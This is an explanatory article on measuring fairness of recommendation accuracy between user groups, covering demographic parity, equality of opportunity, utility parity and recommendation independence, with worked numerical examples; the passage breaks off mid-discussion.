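# Fairness of recommendation accuracy between user groups: equality of opportunity, demographic parity and causal notions

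## Recommenders, accuracy measures and the criteria from classification

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user, usually based on what users have chosen before. Shops, streaming services, news sites and job boards use such systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. The systems do not serve everyone equally well. One may find the films men want more reliably than the films women want, or work better for young users than for old ones. Research on the fairness of recommendation accuracy concerns how to measure such gaps, when they are unjust, and what, if anything, the system's operator should do about them.

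The harm done by poor recommendations depends on what is being recommended. A poor list of films wastes an evening. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) point out in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* that candidates on a job platform mostly interact with the offers at the top of the list, so the quality of the ranking can affect a career.

Most criteria in this field come from earlier work on classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no answer about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. Whether a criterion still works for a list of recommended films depends on how the recommender produces the list and how researchers score it.

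### From interaction history to top-K list

Recommenders use interaction histories, the records of items each user has clicked, rated, bought or played. Together, these histories form the user-item matrix, which has one row for each user and one column for each item. A filled cell holds either explicit feedback, such as a star rating, or implicit feedback, such as a purchase. Nearly all the cells are empty. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that most users have not consumed most items, and most have not rated everything they did consume. An empty cell therefore does not show that the user dislikes the item.

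Collaborative filtering is the family of methods that estimates the empty cells from the pattern of the filled ones, without looking at what the items are. It rests on the idea that people who agreed in the past will agree again. The simplest version finds users whose rows resemble yours and averages their ratings. A more compact version, matrix factorisation, assigns a short list of numbers to every user (the user embedding, $p_u$) and to every item (the item embedding, $q_i$). The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is the inner product of the two:

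$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i$$

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for action and the second for slow drama. In real models the numbers have no labels. For a user at (0.9, 0.2), a film at (1.0, 0.1) scores 0.92 and a film at (0.3, 0.8) scores 0.43. Training adjusts all these numbers until the scores match the filled cells as closely as possible. Some methods fit only the order of the scores, adjusting the numbers until items a user has chosen score above items the user has not.

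The system then scores every item that is new to the user, sorts the items by score and shows the first K, called the top-K list. K is small, often between 5 and 20, because users have limited attention (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*). Neural networks and, more recently, large language models can replace the inner product, but the output is still a short ordered list.

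A recommender can be more accurate for some groups of users than for others even if nobody enters a sensitive attribute, a trait such as gender, age or ethnicity by which researchers group users for a fairness test. Training usually minimises error summed over all users, so errors on tastes that only a small group shares add little to the total. Deleting the gender column also does not guarantee that a model ignores gender, because the rest of the data may carry the same information implicitly, as Rampisela (2026) remarks in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*.

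### Scoring a list

The direct way to evaluate a recommendation list is to show it to people, either in a laboratory study or in a live trial on the platform. Both are slow and expensive, so most research on fairness in recommenders relies on offline evaluation, which needs only a stored dataset. The researcher hides part of each user's history, trains the model on the rest, and counts how many of the hidden items appear in the list. The researcher also excludes each user's training items from the list, so that repeating them cannot raise the model's score.

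By convention, the relevant items in this setting are the hidden ones. They stand in for everything the user would have liked, which nobody has recorded. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes them as a proxy for "the unobserved true preference". How much this proxy distorts comparisons between groups is a separate dispute.

Write $R_u$ for the set of relevant items of user $u$, and $L_u$ for the user's top-K list. Precision is the share of shown items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are shown:

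$$\text{Precision@}K(u) = \frac{|R_u \cap L_u|}{K} \qquad \text{Recall@}K(u) = \frac{|R_u \cap L_u|}{|R_u|}$$

Neither measure depends on the order of the list. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, does. Each relevant item on the list earns credit that shrinks with its position, and the total is then divided by the best total that any list could have earned for that user. In the form that *Correct and Weight* (2026) gives:

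$$\text{NDCG@}K(u) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_u \cap L_u} 1/\log_2(1 + \text{rank}(i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{\min(K,\,|R_u|)} 1/\log_2(1 + j)}$$

Suppose a user has three hidden items and sees a list of five, with hidden items in positions 2 and 5. Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. For NDCG@5, position 2 contributes $1/\log_2 3 = 0.63$ and position 5 contributes $1/\log_2 6 = 0.39$, for a total of 1.02. The best possible list has the three hidden items in positions 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.02/2.13, or 0.48. Moving the two items up to positions 1 and 2 would raise NDCG@5 to 0.77 and leave precision and recall unchanged.

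Researchers compute these numbers for each user and average them. The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups' averages. (Where a system predicts star ratings and produces no list, the gap is the difference in average prediction error.)

Recommenders' accuracy scores are low in practice. In *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021) trained one standard model on a well-known set of film ratings and evaluated the same predictions with ten software libraries. Precision@20 was 0.058, a little more than one relevant film per list of twenty, and recall@20 was 0.096. More than half the users got a list with nothing relevant on it. Even an accuracy gap of one percentage point would be a large relative difference at that level.

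The libraries agreed on precision and recall but not on NDCG. Seven of the ten returned an NDCG of 0.093. Others returned 0.08 or 0.09 because they weighted items by rating or used a different logarithm, and one returned 0.463 because a bug had removed the division by the ideal score. Tamm and colleagues also checked fifteen papers that introduced new models, and in seven they could not tell which version of a measure the researchers had meant. NDCG gaps from different studies are therefore not always comparable. *Talos* (2026) treats precision and recall as the more widespread measures in current systems, though fairness studies commonly report NDCG too.

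### Fairness criteria for a yes-or-no decision

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) has shaped the field's vocabulary more than any other paper. For a loan decision, let $A$ be the person's group, 0 or 1. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, with $Y=1$ if the person would repay the loan, and let $\hat Y$ be the decision, with $\hat Y=1$ if the loan is granted.

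Demographic parity requires that the decision be statistically independent of the group, so that both groups get loans at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equality of opportunity applies the same requirement only to people who would repay:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$$

The quantity on each side is the true positive rate, which is another name for recall. Equalized odds adds a matching condition for the people who would default, whose chance of getting a loan anyway (the false positive rate) must also be equal:

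$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=1), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. A bank could satisfy it by lending to reliable applicants in one group and to randomly chosen applicants in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that lends to exactly those who will repay. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds always allow the perfect predictor.

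They tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days in the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, and sets cut-off scores to maximize profit under one of five rules.

| Rule for the cut-off scores | Share of maximum profit |
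|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage but reduced profit by 30%. Equality of opportunity removed the disadvantage and reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for some groups, and the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the group with the worst predictions. Borrowers of all groups who would have repaid then found loans slightly harder to get. This is close to what philosophers call levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse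 off, and the same worry applies to recommenders.

The choice of criterion depends on what one believes about the data. Ekstrand and colleagues use a distinction from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian to link demographic parity to the assumption that "we're all equal". Under this assumption, the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the task, so a difference in recorded outcomes is a product of discrimination. Equality of opportunity relies instead on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the recorded outcomes are accurate and unbiased. For a recommender, this would mean that a user's clicks accurately record what the user wants.

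These criteria all use only the group, the true outcome and the decision (or the score behind it), and Hardt and colleagues prove with two imaginary worlds that this can be too little. In one world, the best available score adds or subtracts points for group membership itself, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. The joint statistics of group, outcome and score are identical in the two worlds, so no test that relies only on them can distinguish the two scores. Distinguishing them would require assumptions about what causes what, which causal criteria include. The best known of these criteria is counterfactual fairness, which Rampisela describes as requiring that people receive the same outcome they would have received as members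 of another group.

### What changes when the decision is a list

One could treat a recommender as a binary classifier of user-item pairs, where a pair is classified as positive if the item makes the user's list. The formulas for the classification criteria then apply unchanged, but they give odd results.

Demographic parity is trivial when every user gets K items from the same catalogue, because the rate of positive decisions is then the same for all groups. It constrains the system only if it is applied to each item, so that a given film or job is as likely to appear on a woman's list as on a man's. Equalized odds also constrains the system much less than in ordinary classification. With 10,000 items in the catalogue and 10 on the list, no user's false positive rate can exceed about 0.1%, so the condition on false positives nearly holds automatically.

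Equality of opportunity still means equal recall in recommendation, but Vassøy and Langseth point out that the length of the list is fixed while the number of relevant items varies from user to user. Suppose that each member of one group has 40 hidden relevant items, each member of the other has 4, and a perfect recommender fits as many of them as it can into lists of ten. Recall is then 10/40, or 0.25, for the first group and 1.0 for the second, while precision is 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Recall favours the second group and precision favours the first, although no user could have received a better list. For loans, the great attraction of equality of opportunity is that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, but a perfect recommender can fail it.

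The conflict does not depend on the recommender being perfect. Both measures count the same hits, so for any user

$$K \times \text{Precision@}K = |R_u| \times \text{Recall@}K$$

If everyone in one group has more relevant items than everyone in the other, equal average precision forces unequal average recall, unless the system finds no relevant items for anyone. NDCG gives both groups a perfect 1.0 in the example because it compares each user's list with the best list possible for that user. So does a variant of recall that divides by K when a user has more than K relevant items. Taturyan and colleagues normalise their measure of utility because users with fewer interactions would otherwise score lower whatever the system did. The choice of measure may therefore determine which group appears disadvantaged.

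A loan applicant receives one decision, but a recommender's user receives one for each item, so a group's recall can be either averaged over users or pooled over items. Suppose a group has two members, and their lists include 1 of 1 relevant item for the first and 5 of 20 for the second. Averaged over users, the group's recall is 0.63. Pooled over items, following the classification formula literally, it is 6/21, or 0.29. Averaging over users is the usual practice, and it gives a user with few relevant items the same weight as a user with many.

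The remedy for loans does not work for recommenders either. A bank that approves too few good borrowers from one group can lower that group's cut-off, but a recommender with ten slots has no cut-off to lower and can improve a group's recall only by choosing better items for its members. Moving an item up a ranking also pushes other items down, whereas a classifier's decision about one case can change without affecting its other decisions, as Taturyan and colleagues observe.

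A positive prediction also has a different value in recommendation than in loan decisions. Everyone who applies for a loan wants it, and is pleased to get it even if the bank has made a mistake. A false positive in a recommender is, as Vassøy and Langseth put it, just an item on the list that the user does not care for, and it takes up a slot. Users also don't all want the same outcome. A horror film can be a good recommendation for one person and a bad one for another, and only the person watching can judge. That is a strong reason to condition on relevance, as equality of opportunity does.

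The reason is weaker for items whose value most people would recognise, such as the better-paid jobs and lower-interest credit cards that Ekstrand and colleagues mention. Recommending these items is closer to offering a loan, and a woman may still have a complaint even if her list accurately matches her history of clicking on badly paid jobs.

### Users and providers

A recommender affects both its users and the musicians, sellers, authors and employers behind the items, whom the literature calls providers. Exposure is scarce for providers, and a musician whose songs are never recommended loses plays and royalties. Fairness criteria for providers often have the same names as those for users. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), for instance, equality of opportunity means that equally relevant items from different groups of items have equal chances of being shown. This requirement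 applies to songs or sellers and does not directly address how well the recommender serves women or older listeners.

The roles can also switch within a single company. A job seeker is a user when the platform recommends vacancies and an item when it recommends candidates to a recruiter. The distinction still matters because providers compete for exposure, since only one song can be first on a list. A good list for one user normally takes nothing from other users, though scarce goods such as jobs are an exception. Inequality between users therefore doesn't usually result from dividing up a fixed amount of accuracy. The four positions below concern fairness to users.

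On one view, adapted from equality of opportunity, a recommender is fair when it is equally accurate for every group. On another, based on demographic parity, groups should receive the same recommendations, whatever their members have tended to choose. On a causal view, any influence of group membership on what a user sees is unfair, even if the group averages are equal. A fourth view, opposed to all of these, is that unequal accuracy can be fair and that a gap between groups does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged.

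## Equal accuracy for every group

The case for equal accuracy starts from the purpose of a recommender, which is to find what each user wants. On this view, fairness means doing this equally well for all users. Groups may get different recommendations, because only the match between recommendations and what users want counts. For example, it is fair to recommend romances to a woman and westerns to a man if that is what each wants, but unfair to her if the system reliably finds his westerns and misses half her romances. Vassøy and Langseth call this family of criteria utility-based fairness.

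Recorded choices differ between groups. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) looked at five film genres in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings widely used in the field. Women had rated an average of 55 romances and 52 action films each, while men had rated 37 romances and 83 action films. A system that recommended the same mix of genres to everyone would serve at least one of these groups less well than it could.

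Yao and Huang also give a reason to attribute some accuracy gaps to the system. Their example is a university that recommends courses. In 2010 women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science, so a model trained on past ratings learns about computer science courses mostly from men and may underestimate how much a woman would enjoy one. To see whether this can happen even when every rating is truthful, they simulated 400 students and 300 courses. Students who enjoyed science and technology liked a course in these subjects with probability 0.8, and other students with probability 0.2. Half of each gender enjoyed these subjects in the balanced version, compared with a fifth of the women and four fifths of the men in the unbalanced version. Yao and Huang also varied which courses each type of student tended to rate. They then trained a matrix factorisation model and compared its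 predictions with the true preferences.

Both distortions made the errors for women and men more unequal, and combining them had the largest effect. Since the ratings were accurate, the inequality came from what the model learned from an unbalanced sample. A simulation like this can prove only that the mechanism is possible, but that is enough to show that a group can get poor recommendations even if its tastes are predictable.

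### From the true positive rate to NDCG

For top-K lists, the true positive rate in equality of opportunity becomes recall, the chance that an item the user wants is shown. The criterion then reads:

$$P(i \in L_u \mid i \in R_u, A=0) = P(i \in L_u \mid i \in R_u, A=1)$$

*Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (2021) makes the same substitution for groups of items. (Philosophers mean much more by equality of opportunity than a matched rate.)

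Recall ignores the order of the list, although users look at the top more than the bottom. Taturyan and colleagues use a more general definition. Let position $j$ receive a share $v_j$ of the user's attention, with shares that never increase down the list and add up to 1. The utility of a ranking for a user is the attention that falls on relevant items, divided by the most that any ranking could have directed to them:

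$$U(u) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_u} v_{\text{rank}(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|R_u|} v_j}$$

If the top K positions share the attention equally and the rest get none, the formula reduces to the number of hits divided by the smaller of K and $|R_u|$, which is recall with a capped denominator. If attention instead falls off as $1/\log_2(1+j)$ and stops after position K, the formula gives NDCG@K. Capped recall and NDCG are therefore the same quantity under different assumptions about how people read a list.

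The ideal has shifted slightly from equal recall to equal NDCG. Equal recall, taken literally from classification, gives every wanted item the same chance of being shown. Equal NDCG gives users in both groups, on average, the same fraction of the best list the system could have made for them, which is closer to serving people equally well.

### Group averages

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, wrote the criterion in a form that accepts any measure of list quality. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two groups of users, and let $M(W_i)$ be the quality of the list $W_i$ that user $i$ receives. User-oriented group fairness (UGF) requires that

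$$\text{UGF} = \left| \frac{1}{|Z_1|}\sum_{i \in Z_1} M(W_i) - \frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i \in Z_2} M(W_i) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the operator will tolerate. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is equal accuracy. $M$ can be NDCG or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Li and colleagues compared the most active 5% of Amazon customers with the rest. Among grocery shoppers, a matrix factorisation model had an average NDCG@10 of 0.70 for the active customers and 0.43 for the others, giving a UGF of about 0.28. The scores are high because each test ranked the held-out purchases against only 100 other products. They then re-ranked the lists to narrow such gaps.

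Not everyone would count an accuracy gap between more and less active users as a question of fairness. Vassøy and Langseth's survey excludes studies that group users by activity because recommending to people with short histories is an old engineering problem, known as cold start, with its own methods. The formula works for any two groups of people, so the reason to care about a gap has to come from which groups are chosen.

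With more than two groups, researchers must also decide how to combine the differences. *Multi-FR* (2021) averages the gaps between all pairs of groups, and *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (2021) takes the standard deviation across groups. Both measures can be small even when one group is served much worse than the rest. If six age groups have an NDCG of 0.30 and a seventh has 0.20, the average gap between pairs is 0.029 and the standard deviation is 0.035, although the seventh group's NDCG is a third lower than the others'.

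A fairness score based on the difference in accuracy can also mislead when accuracies are low. For a job recommender, *Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024) proposes a score of 1 minus the difference in accuracy between men and women. Recommenders often have accuracies near 0.1. A system with an accuracy of 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women would score 0.95 out of 1, even though it is half as accurate for women.

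### Utility parity and the mix of users

Taturyan and colleagues call their version of equal accuracy "utility parity". It requires the two groups' average utilities, $U_0$ and $U_1$, to be equal. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring the system's overall average utility to stay the same when the mix of users changes.

The proof is short. Let $\xi$ be the share of users who belong to group 1. The average over all users is then

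$$\Phi(\xi) = \xi\, U_1 + (1-\xi)\, U_0 = U_0 + \xi\,(U_1 - U_0)$$

This is a straight line whose slope is the accuracy gap. If the gap is zero, the average is the same for every mix. Conversely, if the average is the same for two different shares $\xi$ and $\xi'$, then $(\xi - \xi')(U_1 - U_0) = 0$, so the gap must be zero. The average changes most when the population goes from entirely one group to entirely the other, and that change equals the gap.

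Suppose a job platform has an average utility of 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women. If it expands into new sectors and the share of women rises from 30% to 60%, its overall average falls from 0.37 to 0.34, although no individual is served worse. Under utility parity, the overall average would not have changed. An operator who wants predictable quality therefore has a practical reason to care about parity. This result covers only changes in the groups' shares, and it assumes that the members of each group behave as before and the ranking policy stays the same.

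The theorem adds little as a moral argument because it restates parity in other words. Someone who thinks a particular gap between groups is fair will also think it harmless that average accuracy changes with the mix of users.

A flat line can also be a low one. Malitesta, Marras and colleagues (2024), in *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?*, compared eleven trained models on MovieLens and included a recommender that picks films at random. Its recall for men and women differed by 0.01 percentage points, a smaller gap than any trained model achieved, but its average recall was 0.61%, against 6% to 11% for the trained models. Taturyan and colleagues deal with this by adding a target $t$ for the average utility. They limit the mean squared distance between $\Phi(\xi)$ and $t$ over a range of possible mixes, which splits into two parts:

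$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi(\xi)-t)^2\big] = (U_1-U_0)^2\,\text{Var}(\xi) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\xi)]-t\big)^2$$

The first term grows with the gap between the groups, and the second grows with the distance between the average and the target. If a system serves all groups equally badly, the first term is zero but the second is still large.

### Four ways to be wrong about ratings

A system that predicts ratings can overestimate or underestimate how much a user likes a course, and the two errors have different consequences. Yao and Huang define four measures to distinguish them.

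For each course $j$, let $e_w(j)$ be the average predicted rating minus the average actual rating among the women who rated it, and let $e_m(j)$ be the same for men. A positive number means that the model overestimates the group's liking for the course. With $n$ courses, the measures are:

$$\text{Value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big| e_w(j) - e_m(j) \big|$$

$$\text{Absolute} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Big| |e_w(j)| - |e_m(j)| \Big|$$

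$$\text{Underestimation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big| \max(0,-e_w(j)) - \max(0,-e_m(j)) \big|$$

$$\text{Overestimation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big| \max(0,e_w(j)) - \max(0,e_m(j)) \big|$$

Value unfairness occurs when the system's errors favour one group and disadvantage the other, for instance when it recommends engineering to men who have no interest in it but not to women who do. Absolute unfairness considers only the size of the errors, and occurs when the system predicts one group's preferences more accurately than the other's. Underestimation unfairness matters when missing a recommendation is harmful, as for a gifted student who never hears of the subject she would have excelled in. Overestimation unfairness matters when each recommendation takes time to check, so that bad suggestions waste more of one group's time.

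The measures can disagree about the same course:

| Errors for one course | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 0.5 too low, men 0.5 too high | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Women 1 too low, men correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Women 1 too high, men correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both groups 0.5 too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the women 2 too high, half 2 too low, men correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

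In the top row, the system steers women away from the course and men towards it, but absolute unfairness is zero because the errors are equally large for both groups. Yao and Huang use this case to contrast absolute unfairness with value unfairness.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the measures. The predictions for women are useless and those for men are perfect, yet all four measures are zero, because the formulas average the errors within each group before comparing the groups, so errors of +2 and −2 cancel out. For any course, value unfairness equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. The formulas therefore rule out a case that Yao and Huang describe, in which absolute unfairness is high because women's predicted ratings are off by two points "in either direction" and men's are within one point, while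 value unfairness may be low. To measure whether a system predicts one group's ratings less accurately, one would have to take the size of each user's error before averaging.

### How the measure decides the verdict

For top-K lists, the choice of measure matters just as much, and its effect depends on how good the lists are. Suppose two users each get a list of ten items from a catalogue of 1,000, where one user has 2 relevant items and the other has 20. The table gives each user's score for the best possible list and expected score for a random one.

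| | Best list, 2 relevant | Best list, 20 relevant | Random list, 2 relevant | Random list, 20 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Precision@10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| F1@10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| NDCG@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.020 |

With the best lists, F1 is higher for the same user as precision is, and only NDCG is equal for both. A random list serves both users equally badly, but only recall is then equal, while NDCG is more than three times as high for the user with 20 relevant items. A random list is likely to contain more items relevant to that user, and dividing by the ideal score does not fully correct for this. Since real recommenders are usually much closer to random than to perfect, a difference in NDCG between heavy and light users need not mean that the model predicts heavy users' preferences better.

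The random recommender that Malitesta and colleagues tested fits this pattern on MovieLens. Its recall was almost identical for men and women, but its NDCG differed by 0.19 percentage points, a sixth of its average NDCG of 1.14%. A random recommender chooses films without regard to the user, so the difference probably arose because men and women had different numbers of held-out films. The pattern did not appear in their other dataset, of visits to places in Tokyo.

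The F1 scores of Li and colleagues have a similar problem. A perfect list scores only 0.18 on F1@10 for a customer with one held-out purchase, but 0.67 for a customer with five. In the grocery data, the active customers averaged 0.36 and the rest 0.14. Some of that gap comes from how F1 is calculated, since active customers tend to have more purchases to hold out.

Which trained model is fairer also depends on the accuracy measure. On MovieLens, Malitesta and colleagues found that ItemkNN, which recommends films similar to those a user has already chosen, had a recall gap of 1.08 percentage points and an NDCG gap of 1.98. MultiVAE, a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it, had gaps of 0.48 and 2.43. MultiVAE is therefore fairer than ItemkNN when accuracy is measured by recall, but less fair when it is measured by NDCG.

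All of these comparisons also assume what Ekstrand and colleagues call measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same satisfaction in both groups. If older users click less than equally satisfied younger users, a measure based on clicks will show a gap in satisfaction that doesn't exist.

### What an average can hide

Averaging recall over a group's users and pooling their relevant items can rank groups differently, because pooling gives more weight to users with many relevant items. Suppose one group has two users whose lists include 1 of 1 and 4 of 20 relevant items, and another has two users whose lists each include 2 of 5. The first group's recall is 0.60 when averaged over users but 0.24 when pooled, while the second group's is 0.40 either way.

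Li and colleagues average over users, as do Taturyan and colleagues. This fits the argument for equal accuracy better, because people have an equal claim to good service whether they watch one film a month or twenty. Yao and Huang instead compare the groups on each course and then average over the courses, so a seminar with five ratings counts as much as an introductory lecture with five hundred.

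Equal averages can hide users who are served very badly. Ekstrand and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system is accurate for some users and quite inaccurate for others, so the average describes nobody's experience. Two groups could each be split like this and have the same mean, so group criteria cannot detect the problem. It falls under individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated alike.

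Taturyan and colleagues address another way that unequal accuracy can be hidden, which is when gaps in different categories of items cancel out. A job platform might serve men better for managerial positions and women better for administrative ones, yet show no overall gap. Their remedy, conditional utility parity, splits each user's utility by item category and requires the group averages to be equal in every category. Because the parts add up to the total, parity in every category guarantees parity overall, but the reverse does not hold.

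They showed this on a simulated platform with 8,000 users and 300 job offers. Men and women had the same true interests, but the training data left out some of the women's interest in managerial offers and some of the men's interest in administrative ones. As the share of missing records grew, service got worse for women on managerial offers and for men on administrative ones. The overall gap between men and women stayed close to zero, so a system required only to satisfy utility parity had nothing to correct. They designed the simulation to be symmetric, and real gaps will rarely cancel so neatly. But better administrative offers for other women hardly compensate a woman who is denied good managerial ones.

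One problem with conditional utility parity, which Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a gap between groups within a category may partly reflect how often each group is interested in that category. Suppose every user wants exactly one film, which is science fiction for 60% of men and 30% of women, and the system puts the right film at the top of every list. Every user has a utility of 1, but the average utility from science fiction is 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, so a perfect recommender violates the criterion. The recommender could satisfy the criterion only by serving some users worse. Hardt and colleagues raised the same objection to demographic parity.

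Taturyan and colleagues also describe a variant closer to equality of opportunity. It counts only users interested in a category and compares their utility with the best possible for that category. In the example, the men and women who want science fiction would both score 1. However, the category scores no longer add up to the total, so parity in every category no longer guarantees parity overall.

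Taturyan and colleagues describe two earlier methods that define fairness differently. One requires similar recall for every combination of user group and item category, so recall must also be similar across categories such as science fiction and romance. The other compares the share of each category in men's and women's recommendation lists. It ignores whether users wanted the items, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

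### Equal accuracy or demographic parity

The term "demographic parity" can mislead here, because some papers use it to mean equal accuracy between groups. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, say that demographic parity holds when groups of users "experience the same level of recommendation utility", which they measure by NDCG or precision. Malitesta and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, also describe gaps in NDCG and recall as violations of demographic parity. This usage makes some sense if one treats the quality of service as the outcome, since equal quality is then an equal outcome for each group.

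Calling equal NDCG "demographic parity" conflicts with the term's usual meaning. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) measures demographic parity by the difference between the groups' average predicted ratings, which an auditor can calculate without knowing what any user wants. NDCG, recall and precision all require knowing which items are relevant to each user, so equal NDCG is a form of equal accuracy.

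Giving groups similar recommendations can conflict with giving them equally accurate ones. Malitesta and colleagues also tested a recommender that offers everyone the most popular items, which comes about as close as possible to giving men and women the same list. On both of their datasets, this recommender had a larger NDCG gap between men and women than any of the eleven trained models.

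## The same recommendations for every group

The case for giving groups the same recommendations is much stronger for opportunities such as jobs, housing and courses than for films, because these recommendations can affect what a person goes on to earn or study. A recommender that shows everyone the same popular films treats men and women alike in one sense, even if the list suits men better, but few people would defend this approach. Vassøy and Langseth give the example of job recommendation, where a system that learns from biased historical data may associate one gender with lower wages, or steer job seekers towards careers stereotypically linked to their gender.

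Accuracy measured on past choices can miss this. Suppose half the women and half the men on a job platform would click on an engineering job if they saw one, but the platform has shown such jobs to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Then 40% of the men and 10% of the women have clicked on one. A new model learns from some of those clicks, and researchers test it on the rest. If the model predicts clicks perfectly, it recommends engineering jobs to the same 40% of men and 10% of women. It finds every item that counts as relevant for both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero. The test treats women who would have clicked but never saw an engineering job as uninterested. The new model does not show them any either, so they never produce the clicks that could correct it.

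Demographic parity shows the problem because it compares the 40% with the 10% directly, without treating the clicks as the standard. But it would show the same difference if fewer women really were interested.

### Making predicted ratings independent of the group

Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues have worked on this criterion for recommenders since 2012. They call it recommendation independence. Write $\hat R$ for the rating the system predicts and $A$ for the user's group. Independence requires that predicted ratings have the same distribution in both groups:

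$$P(\hat R \mid A=0) = P(\hat R \mid A=1)$$

Nobody could then infer anything about a user's group from a predicted rating. In *Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2016) propose using such recommendations to match job applicants with employers, which they say should not depend on gender or race. They also mention using them to comply with the law, treat content providers fairly and exclude unwanted information.

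Deleting the gender column is not enough to make recommendations independent of gender, because the remaining data may be correlated with it. American banks that refused loans in mostly black districts, a practice known as redlining, did not need to know any applicant's race to discriminate. Independence also rules out such indirect effects.

Kamishima and colleagues enforce independence during training, by adding a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises:

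$$\sum (r - \hat r)^2 + \eta\, D(\hat R, A) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, $D$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the group, and the last term keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ small. With $\eta = 0$ this is ordinary training. A larger $\eta$ makes the predictions less dependent on the group but also less accurate.

The simplest choice of $D$ is the squared difference between the groups' mean predictions, $(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$. Matching means can leave a lot of information about the group behind. If the system predicts a 3 for every woman, and a 1 or a 5 for men in equal numbers, both groups average 3, yet each prediction reveals the user's gender. In *Recommendation Independence* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2018), the researchers therefore introduced methods that also match the variances, without making training more complex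 computationally. Their experiments showed that these methods removed information about the group more effectively. A measure that takes both into account is the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two normal distributions with means $\mu_0, \mu_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0, \sigma_1$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_0\sigma_1}$$

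The first part is zero when the means are equal, and the second when the spreads are equal. For normal distributions, $D=0$ means full independence. Predicted ratings are not exactly normal, so some dependence can remain even when $D=0$.

The accuracy this costs can be small. Suppose the original predictions are the best possible given everything known about each user, including the group, and let $p$ be the share of users in group 1. The smallest increase in mean squared error that makes the means equal is then

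$$p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

If 30% of users are women, and the average prediction is 3.4 stars for women and 3.6 for men, making the averages equal raises the mean squared error by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.0084. A system with a root mean squared error of 0.900 stars would then have one of 0.905. If the predictions are normally distributed, matching their spreads as well adds another $p(1-p)(\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2$ to the mean squared error, where $p$ is the share of women and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the predictions for women and men.

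### From scores to lists

Predicted ratings can become independent of gender while the recommendations stay as segregated as they were. In this example, the smallest change that equalises the means is to add 0.14 stars to every prediction for a woman and subtract 0.06 from every prediction for a man. Adding the same number to all of a user's scores does not change their order, so every user gets the same top-K list as before. Stretching or compressing all of a group's scores to match the spreads does not change the order either.

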